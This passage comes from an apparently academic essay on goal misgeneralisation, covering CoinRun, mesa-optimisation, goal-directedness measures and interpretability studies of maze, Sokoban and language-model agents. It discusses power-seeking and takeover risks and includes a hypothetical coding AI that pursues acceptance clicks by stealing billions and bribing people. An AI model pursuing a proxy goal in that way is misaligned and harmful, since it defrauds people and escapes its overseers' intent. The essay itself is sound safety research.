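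The primates show the risk in that last step. Their ancestors were unlikely to encounter condoms, and behaviour that had served genetic fitness for millions of years stopped doing so once condoms became available. For AI, too, much depends on whether the likely situations include those that a system can create for itself once it is more capable.

Even if goal reductionism is right, the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralisation still hold. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, and the definitions require only goals of this kind. Belrose and Pope expect an AI to show the goals that its training data illustrate, but the CoinRun data illustrate both getting the coin and reaching the wall. They acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations. In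 one network trained on CoinRun, the pattern of reaching the wall was more influential, and the agent ran past the coin.

### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) gives a much stricter account of what it takes to have a goal. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what the system is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A system can have a purpose without a goal. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't optimise anything when it labels a picture.

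In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an *optimiser* is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters, and it is called the *base optimiser*. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the network is a *mesa-optimiser*.

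Hubinger said on AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define, and he contrasted this mechanistic definition with approaches such as Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes goals to predict behaviour. A companion post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, discusses which tasks encourage search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training need not produce a mesa-optimiser, but human survival on the savanna seems to have benefited from one. According to the post, it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimiser, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

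Both 2022 papers avoid this difficulty by not requiring search. *Goal Misgeneralization* treats mesa-optimisation as one type of goal misgeneralisation, in which the model searches for ways to achieve an explicit objective. Langosco and colleagues treat them as separate phenomena that can overlap, which is more accurate because a mesa-optimiser could search for exactly what its designers wanted and so have no wrong goal. It could also pursue the right objective by undesirable means, as a forecasting system would if it made its own predictions come true. Langosco and colleagues add that, under a broad enough definition, mesa-optimisation might be equivalent to goal misgeneralisation whenever the learned objective is wrong.

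An experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates why search seems unnecessary. In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually destroys the whole forest, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, because "chop trees as fast as possible" and "chop trees sustainably" had fitted the agent's experience equally well. A rule such as "chop any tree within reach" would have had the same result without any search.

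The agent eventually recovered by learning to show almost no preference for trees when six or fewer were left and a strong preference when there were seven or more. This successful behaviour also looks like a simple rule. If, because the agent was only following a heuristic, we refuse to say that it had a wrong goal when it cleared the forest, we should also hesitate to say that it later acquired the right goal.

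### Could heuristics lead to power-seeking?

Much of the concern about wrong goals comes from the argument that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a highly capable AI with the wrong goal would have a reason to take power from people. An AI that acted on competing heuristics might have no such reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system can respond to the usefulness of power without being a perfectly rational maximiser.

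Their first argument is that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI superior to people at virtually all cognitive tasks, will be able to plan. A network trained with "model-free" methods can still learn to plan, because the term describes how training updates the network, not how the network chooses its actions. They expect such a system to plan because planning is so flexible and useful. This is plausible, but they also count planning among the abilities that define artificial general intelligence, so it would be surprising if such a system lacked it.

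They then suppose that the system cannot plan. Training selects useful heuristics, and acquiring power is often useful, so the heuristics themselves might include dangerous forms of power-seeking. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that in some people this might come from learned heuristics rather than a plan.

The agent in Keys and Chests is a modest example of the mechanism, since it hoarded keys without having to work out that they would help. But it also chased the pictures of keys in its own inventory, and a system that makes this kind of mistake would probably be unable to take over the world.

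Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also appeal to a result by Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. That result covers optimal policies, and later work extended it to a class of suboptimal ones, but a policy made up of heuristics need not belong to that class. Whether such a policy seeks power depends on what training rewarded and on whether the same cues appear after training.

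Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems governed by heuristics may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They list AI that follows heuristics without planning as a possible way to reduce the risk of a takeover. If they are right, a system without goals could still be dangerous, but whether a system has goals would affect how dangerous it is.

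### What "goal" adds to "generalised badly"

Even if a policy may have only heuristics, dropping the word "goal" and saying only that the system generalised badly would lose a useful distinction. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent also generalised badly when it skilfully followed a bot along the wrong route, but there it lost many points, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually score 0 or 1.

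The description "its goal is to follow its partner" also helps predict what the agent will do with another bot that takes a different wrong route. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the agent represents following as an end or just responds to the sight of a bot. Competence and coherence are enough for this use of "goal", and Shah and colleagues' definition requires nothing more.

However, we can't tell from a system's competence and coherence in familiar conditions whether it would find new means to the same end. Some of the worst predicted outcomes of goal misgeneralisation depend on the system doing so. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes software and has learned to pursue people's clicks on the button that accepts its work. At first, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Later the AI breaks into financial systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people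 to click. An AI that had merely learned to produce the kind of code people accept would keep writing code.

Both of these imagined systems could meet the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralisation, provided the second kept producing code that looked acceptable but that nobody could use. Only the first has a goal by the standard of the blocked-route test. Arguing from an observed case of goal misgeneralisation to this kind of danger requires evidence that the system can change its methods when the old ones stop working. The CoinRun agent's runs show that it passes displaced coins, but not what it would do if its usual route to the wall were blocked.

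## Reading a goal off behaviour

Under the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralisation, an agent has a goal if that goal explains its behaviour. Dennett argued that having a goal amounts to little more than this. If he is right, someone who sees the CoinRun agent run past coins and concludes that it is trying to reach the right-hand end may be stating a fact about the agent, whatever is happening inside its network.

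### Dennett's patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the *physical stance* by calculating how currents flow through its chips, or from the *design stance* by assuming that it works as intended and reading its program. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, so we expect a good move. An opponent at the board can use only the intentional stance, because the other two would take far too long.

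In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claims that to have beliefs and desires just is to be "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. "Voluminously" matters because trivial predictions are easy to make. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that, so ascribing the desire doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do.

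Dennett argues that a goal need not be stored anywhere in the system. In his example, the designer of one chess program says that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps an opponent predict the rival program's play, although no part of that program represents the aim. The early queen moves result from many other rules acting together.

*Real Patterns* (1991) argues that such patterns are real, using the Game of Life, in which the squares of a grid turn on or off depending on their neighbours' states. One arrangement of five squares, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. The rules cover only squares and their neighbours, but someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen using a fraction of the calculation. The pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way, even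 if predictions based on them are sometimes wrong.

On this view, the CoinRun agent could consist entirely of heuristics and still have the goal of reaching the right-hand end. "It heads right" is enough to predict most of a run, and it is far shorter than a list of the network's parameters. But Dennett gives no figure for how much a goal must help with prediction before we can say the agent has it.

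### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Like the agent and device mixtures, their measure asks how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it compares the goal with random choice instead of with a set of rules. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a goal written as a utility function $U$, it is

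$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when making it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies that contains the most random policy for each achievable level of success at $U$. This adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal. The formula measures how much better the best-fitting model policy predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

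Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2$, about −0.50. A random guess between the two options gets $\ln 0.5$, about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

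We can apply the same calculation to a simplified version of CoinRun. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with an end wall on one side, chosen at random. It always runs to the wall. In training the coin is always beside the wall, so the agent scores 0.69 for both "get to the wall" and "get the coin". In testing the coin is on a random side. The agent still scores 0.69 for the wall, but it scores 0 for the coin because it reaches the coin only half the time.

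If we always put the coin on the side opposite the wall, however, the agent's score for the coin goes back up to 0.69. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on a goal is an accident, and a policy that never gets the coin is as predictable as one that always does. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for a policy that does worse than random, which changes the agent's score for the coin to −0.69.

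MEG also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when the situation changes, whereas a spurious goal correlates with behaviour only in training. The corridor illustrates this idea, but they leave developing it to future work. They also warn that MEG may be intractable to compute in large environments.

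### Unwilling or unable

A low score for the intended goal could also mean that the agent is pursuing that goal badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this as a general problem for behavioural measures, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how fully a system uses the capabilities it has. Their measure is

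$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its capabilities}-\text{random score}}$$

where each score is an average. A system that makes full use of its capabilities gets 1, and one that does no better than random gets 0.

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the system can measure it any number of times, but every measurement contains some error. With five blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. Suppose a system measures well enough to average 17, which is 2 centimetres more than random choice. If its towers average 16.6, it gains only 1.6 of those 2 centimetres, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. If they average 17, its goal-directedness is 1, even though a system that measured better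 could build taller towers.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a system could do by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests. They tested eight language models in March and April 2025, all since overtaken by newer ones. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but started building without taking them. On another task, two models made mistakes but still scored very high for goal-directedness, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

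This approach could help separate goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation. If separate tests show that an agent can recognise a displaced coin and can run, jump and reach it, its failure to fetch coins is not due to a missing skill. But if the coin is at the bottom of a pool and the agent can't swim, the measure gives no result. Full use of its skills and random movement would both earn nothing, so the formula divides by zero. To distinguish an agent that waits at the water's edge from one that runs past, we would have to give credit for getting close to the coin.

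A low score also doesn't show that the system has some other goal. Everitt and colleagues assess only the goal stated in the prompt. They suggest that training to keep answers short might compete with careful measurement, but a model could also neglect measurement without pursuing anything else.

### A reward for every policy

Shah and colleagues require the behaviour to fit some unintended goal, but this rules out no behaviour if any goal is allowed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a one-line proof that every policy is optimal for some reward function. In each situation, that function gives 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to every other action, so the policy always scores 0, the highest possible total.

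If any goal that fits an agent's behaviour counted as its goal, then even an agent that freezes at the start of every level, or one whose network a programmer has scrambled, would have a goal, and every capability failure would count as goal misgeneralisation.

The usual reply is to restrict which goals count. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards chosen features of the world, which can exclude the system's own actions. They note that if those actions were included, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. In CoinRun, we might allow only goals about where the agent ends up. An agent that wanders at random would then fit none of them well.

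Another option is to allow every reward function but give some less weight. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a uniform prior over reward functions and discusses a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that gives simpler functions more weight. Under Kosoy's definition, a function that lists the right action for each of a million screens would get much less weight than "get to the wall".

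These restrictions exclude the made-up rewards but not every odd result. Suppose an agent reliably falls into the first pit in each level. "Get to the bottom of a pit" is a simple goal about where the agent ends up, and it fits every run. To find out whether the agent is merely clumsy, we could cover the nearest pit and see if it looks for another. Xu and Rivera describe a causal approach to agency that supports this kind of test, because it counts an AI as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different consequences.

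Someone still has to choose the restriction, and a bad choice can hide a goal. If we measure only where an agent ends up, we may miss that it is trying to get there in as few jumps as possible. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the system has none. This matters less for CoinRun, where an ordinary goal about the agent's position already predicts the runs well.

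### The agent that wants the opposite

Restricting the list of possible goals isn't enough to determine which one an agent has, because its behaviour also depends on how it pursues its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the mapping from a reward function to a policy a *planner*. A rational planner picks the actions that bring the most reward, but other planners make mistakes.

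Consider an agent at a junction, with a coin on the left and a wall on the right. It goes right. All of these descriptions fit:

| How the agent chooses | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | Goes right |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | Goes right |
| Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Goes right |

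The agent in the top row wants to go right, the one in the middle row wants to avoid going right but always makes the worst choice, and the one in the bottom row wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that equivalent descriptions like these exist for every deterministic policy in every environment. We therefore can't tell which description is right by running more experiments, whereas moving the coin does help us tell whether a rational agent wants to get the coin or get to the wall.

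Preferring the simplest description doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the top row into the middle one takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, descriptions like these three are among the simplest that fit. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observations alone can't provide them.

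People are irrational in systematic ways, which is a serious problem for a machine that tries to infer what they want from their behaviour. An assistant that mistook someone's bad habits for their preferences could do a lot of harm. If it watches Alice lose at poker every week, for example, it should not conclude that she enjoys losing.

The problem is less serious for goal misgeneralisation. The rational agent that wants to go right and the irrational one that wants to avoid going right do the same thing in every level, so both descriptions give the same predictions. Under Dennett's intentional stance, we assume the agent is rational and so choose the first. This choice is partly a convention, but it is harmless as long as we use goals only to describe and predict behaviour. It would matter if engineers could replace the agent's reward function without changing its planner, since the two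 agents would then behave differently.

More worryingly, the agent might want the coin and be bad at getting it. An agent that values the coin and always takes the worst option would also go right at the junction. But that agent would have avoided the coin in training, when it was beside the wall, and the real agent collected it. To keep the hypothesis, we would have to suppose that the agent plans well when the coin is beside the wall and takes the worst option when it isn't. That planner is as contrived as "grue", and Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity gives no reason to think it is among the simplest.

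Langosco and colleagues raised the possibility that the agent may not recognise the coin away from the wall. This doubt is not contrived, because such an agent plans sensibly throughout. Shah and colleagues' capability condition is meant to exclude such cases.

### This cheese, any cheese or a full stomach

If a mouse in a grid always goes to the cheese, it might want that particular piece, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how we could tell these goals apart, whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later, and whether it would still want it in another grid. We can always add more detail to a goal, and they see no good way, in general, to decide which details belong. They conclude that several descriptions of a goal can be equally valid if each predicts behaviour well in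 its own context, and that goal-directedness therefore cannot be an objective measure.

Experiments can answer some of these questions. We can swap the cheese for another piece or for bread. We can also feed the mouse first, and if it still runs for the cheese, relief from hunger is a poor explanation. But we can only run so many tests, and there may be no fact about whether a mouse that has never encountered goat's cheese wants it.

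MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation. An agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid next to a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to several. Policies that were optimal for the larger region headed for its nearest squares, so they looked strongly goal-directed towards those squares alone and less so towards the whole region, even though every square in it gave the same reward. The goal that best fit these runs would therefore have been narrower than the rewarded one.

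We can decide whether the CoinRun agent is trying to get the coin without settling such details, just as geographers know that Kathmandu isn't on Mount Everest even if they disagree about exactly where the mountain ends.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument would be stronger if the intended goal were one of several equally good descriptions of the agent's behaviour at test time. Then one observer could say that the agent wanted the coin and another that it wanted the wall, and both would predict its moves. But Shah and colleagues' definition would not count this as goal misgeneralisation, because it covers only behaviour that is inconsistent with the intended goal.

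Another of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, since none leads to any, and they complain that a behavioural definition would therefore make any agent goal-directed towards things it can't affect. MEG avoids this by giving every such policy a score of 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid. This is true, but if we treat MEG as a measure of evidence, 0 is the score we should want, because watching an agent can't show us whether it wants something it can't affect, such as a coin sealed in rock.

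### What past behaviour can predict

On Dennett's account, a goal earns its place by predicting behaviour, so it is fair to ask how far such predictions can reach. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this for an idealised AI about which they make three main assumptions:

- Its beliefs about what each decision would lead to are correct in the environment where we observe it, which they call *grounding*.
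- It chooses whatever it believes will give the highest expected utility.
- We can observe that utility.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Its goal is healthy patients, and it has the exact success rate of each treatment in the training population. We then give it patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Only 40 of every 100 patients in training had that level. Treatment B made all 40 healthy, and treatment A made 20 of them healthy.

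This seems to favour B, but the other 60 patients would have that blood pressure only because of the drug, and the training data don't show how well either treatment would work for them in that condition. The AI might believe that A would help all 60 and B none, and so expect A to help 80 patients and B only 40. Or it might believe the reverse, and expect B to help all 100 and A only 20. Both sets of beliefs fit everything it has done so far, so we can't predict its choice.

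Bellot and colleagues derive a precise condition for when we can. In this simple case, with $z$ for the fixed blood pressure, the AI is certain to prefer B if and only if

$$P_B(z,\ \text{healthy})+P_A(z,\ \text{not healthy})-1>0$$

where each term is the share of all training patients who had that blood pressure and that result under that treatment. The left-hand side is the smallest advantage that the AI could believe B to have. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4. The corresponding figure for A is −0.8, so we can't rule out either treatment.

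If the blood pressure had been more common in training, we might have been able to predict the AI's choice. Suppose 90 patients in 100 had it, and B made 80 of them healthy while A made only 20 healthy. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, so the AI will choose B whatever it believes about the remaining 10 patients. Observing the AI in further environments where its beliefs are correct can also narrow the range. But if it learns only that something about the blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

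Goal misgeneralisation breaks the assumption that we can observe the AI's utility. If the medical AI is pursuing its own notion of health, and we assume nothing about how that relates to the measure we observe, its past behaviour places no limits on what it will prefer. Bellot and colleagues show that an assumption linking the two helps a little. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by our measure are also healthy by the AI's, the smallest possible advantage for B rises from −1, its value with no information, to −0.64, but we still can't predict the AI's choice.

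These results are evidence that we can't predict from training runs alone what an agent will do after a distribution shift. They don't undermine the definitions of goal misgeneralisation, because those classify what the agent does after the shift, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

### Some wrong goal, or this one

"The agent is pursuing some goal other than the coin" is a weaker claim than "the agent is pursuing the wall". Bayes's rule shows how the evidence for them can differ. For two goals $G_1$ and $G_2$ and a set of observed runs $\tau$,

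$$\frac{P(G_1\mid\tau)}{P(G_2\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid G_1)}{P(\tau\mid G_2)}\times\frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

If both goals predict the runs equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who begins by thinking "get to the wall" is three times as likely as "go right" will still think so after a million levels with an ordinary wall at the right-hand end, and someone who began with the opposite odds will keep those. The runs give no evidence about whose prior is better.

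If the agent can pass through the wall, the two goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent that wanted to reach the wall would stop there half the time, and one that wanted to go right would always carry on. Each time the agent carries on, the odds that it wants the wall halve, so starting odds of 3 to 1 fall to about 1 to 341 after ten such runs. After the 114 passes that Langosco and colleagues observed, no sensible prior would leave the wall as a plausible goal.

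We can be confident that an agent's goal isn't to get the coin long before we know what its goal is. Suppose we start with a probability of one half for "get the coin" and one sixth each for "get to the wall", "get to the edge of the level" and "go right". The agent then runs past displaced coins, which is 100 times as likely under each of the other goals as under "get the coin". The probability of "get the coin" falls to about 1%, and each of the others rises to about 33%. So we can be 99% sure that the agent has some unintended goal, but any guess about which one would probably be wrong.

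That 99% depends on our list of hypotheses. If we add an agent that wants the coin but recognises it only beside the wall, and split the non-coin half of the prior equally among four hypotheses instead of three, the new hypothesis ends up with about 25% and the probability of an unintended goal drops to about 74%. Further recordings of the same kind would hardly change that 74%, and naming the proxy more precisely would not change it at all. To raise it, we would need evidence about what the agent can perceive.

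The published definitions need only the weaker claim, since none requires naming the other goal. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy can count as a case of goal misgeneralisation even when no single goal stands out, because the agent mixture adds up the predictions from all the candidate goals.

The objection that naming the proxy goal is a matter of interpretation has some force, but the definitions don't specify what that goal is. Researchers do specify it when they call the CoinRun agent's goal "move right", and they need to if they want to predict what the agent will do next. If a level starts the agent in the middle and its only wall is on the left, an agent that wants to reach the wall will turn round, while one that wants to go right will not.

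## Goals as internal representations

A researcher could look inside the CoinRun agent's network, rather than build another level, to find out whether the agent is heading for the wall or just going right. This makes sense if a system has a goal whenever some state inside it represents an end and steers its actions towards that end. On this view, the network contains a representation of the proxy goal, so identifying that goal is not a matter of interpretation.

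A lift is a simple example. When somebody presses 7, the lift stores a 7 and moves until it reaches the seventh floor. The stored number passes three tests:

1. An engineer can read it and know where the lift is heading.
2. If the engineer changes it to a 4, the lift goes to the fourth floor.
3. It does the same job whichever floor the lift starts from.

Changing a state can change behaviour, as the second test requires, even if the state is only information the system uses to pursue its goal. The lift, for example, also has a sensor that registers which floor it is on. Tampering with the sensor would make the lift stop in the wrong place, but the sensor doesn't hold the lift's destination.

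### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent has two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates the *value* of a situation, which is how much reward is still to come. During training, the actor learns to make moves that lead to situations the critic rates highly. The critic therefore seems an obvious place to look for the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which parts of an image affected the estimate most, and the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

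In the test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor pursuing the critic's highest estimate would have stayed there or come back, but this one always carried on through the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic learned "move to the wall" and the actor learned "move right".

The agent's goal is better attributed to the actor than to the critic, because only the actor chooses moves after training. Changing the critic's output at that point would not change the agent's behaviour. The critic also only predicts reward, and predicting an outcome does not require wanting it. During training, the agent did receive reward when it reached the wall, so the high value the critic assigns to a wall without a coin is better described as a false prediction than as a desire.

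This does not show that the actor represents a goal internally. The researchers inferred "move right" from what the agent did, and a bias towards pressing right would have taken it through the wall just as reliably.

### Cheese channels

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to that corner.

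The researchers collected 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the path distance and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the cheese seems to attract the agent more when it is close on the screen. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which is active, much as shard theory would predict.

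About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Eleven of them appeared to track the cheese. To test this, Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's moves mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

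The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network. Setting a number in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. Moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

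These results bear on whether the CoinRun agent recognises a displaced coin. The maze network's channels respond to cheese well outside the region where it appeared in training, so when the network goes to the corner instead, it is unlikely to have simply failed to detect the cheese.

It is less clear that the channels hold a goal. They may work like the lift's floor sensor, recording where the cheese is while something else in the network determines whether the agent goes there. An agent looking for cheese would also go to a place where the channels falsely recorded it. The agent sometimes fails to go to the edited location, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese, as we would expect if the channels only supplied information.

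Turner, who co-wrote the maze paper, has also found a way to strengthen the proxy. Adding a set of numbers called the "top right vector" to the network's activations attracts the agent to the top-right corner in a range of mazes. This is some evidence that the network has internal machinery for the proxy goal, although the vector might work by changing what the network registers about the maze.

### A plan for pushing boxes

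In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a planner inside a network that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, although nobody had built one into it.

The network stores planned routes in 59 of its 96 channels. A high number at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box or the agent will move right from that square. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and cancel it, which lets another route replace it. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

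To check that the network uses these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from one step to the next. This cut the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box movements also made the agent choose a different move in 86.3% of cases.

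The study also shows why reading a state is weaker evidence than changing it. Earlier researchers had trained *probes*, small models that predict the agent's moves from the network's activations. Edits based on the probe for agent movements changed the agent's move in 20.7% of cases, while edits to the channels themselves changed it in 53.2%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also relied on channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

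The mechanism works in new situations with some adjustment. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser because it searches internally for plans and favours those with a high learned value. The evidence for planning is very good, but the learned value is odd. The training reward deducted 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions scored higher, yet the numbers in the route channels do not depend on route length. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

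The Sokoban network's behaviour therefore shows a preference for short routes that is absent from the values it assigns to routes. Dennett's chess program similarly brings its queen out early although no part of it represents that aim. Someone who defines goals as representations could say that the Sokoban network doesn't have the goal of taking short routes, but then reading its representations would not reveal everything the network reliably tends to achieve.

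### A map that is easier to read than to change

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers trained a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's activations, and it was right about 70% of the time. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were imprecise, but even on the largest grids they were on average less than two steps from the real ones.

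When the researchers compared the model's moves with the decoded maps, an average of 82.5% were optimal on those maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded one. An agent that walks efficiently to the wrong square may still be trying to reach the goal, so these mistakes are not good evidence that it has a different goal. However, the moves fitted the real grid slightly better, with about 87% optimal, so the decoded map only approximates what the model uses.

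A second kind of probe was designed to read the model's plans. The best version correctly predicted the next action 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move in writing, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It predicted all of the next five actions correctly at most 7.3% of the time, which is low but above the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing.

There is much weaker evidence that changing these states changes behaviour. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either for the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing everything the model has computed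 about the grid is similar to giving it another grid, so this result doesn't identify a particular state that holds the goal.

The same study found a possible proxy in the model's behaviour. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it always succeeded. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

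The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. If so, collecting keys is a weak proxy goal, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. Their map probe had labels for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares but not for keys, so it could not show whether the model represented the key as something to collect.

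### One goal, many networks

Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks may represent the same goal in different ways, a possibility philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Two systems that pursue cheese may have little in common internally, and a single system may contain several mechanisms for finding it. A probe that detects the goal in one network could therefore fail to detect it in another.

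*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The larger network had cheese channels, but this one used the same channels for all four objects, and their level of activation depended on which object came next.

In a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any object, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, so the activation level seems to work more like the lift's stored floor number than like its sensor. According to the post, such a large shift may bypass the mechanism the network normally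 uses to select a target. However, setting activations in certain regions to zero, which is within their normal range, reliably kept the agent out of those regions.

Networks may still contain goals even though multiple realisability rules out a universal method for finding them. Some clocks keep time with a pendulum and others with a quartz crystal, so a repairer has to examine each kind separately. Similarly, we can define a goal state by its function, steering the system towards an end, and look for whatever performs that function in each network. But we can only describe this function in terms of behaviour, so the representational account still depends on observing what the system does.

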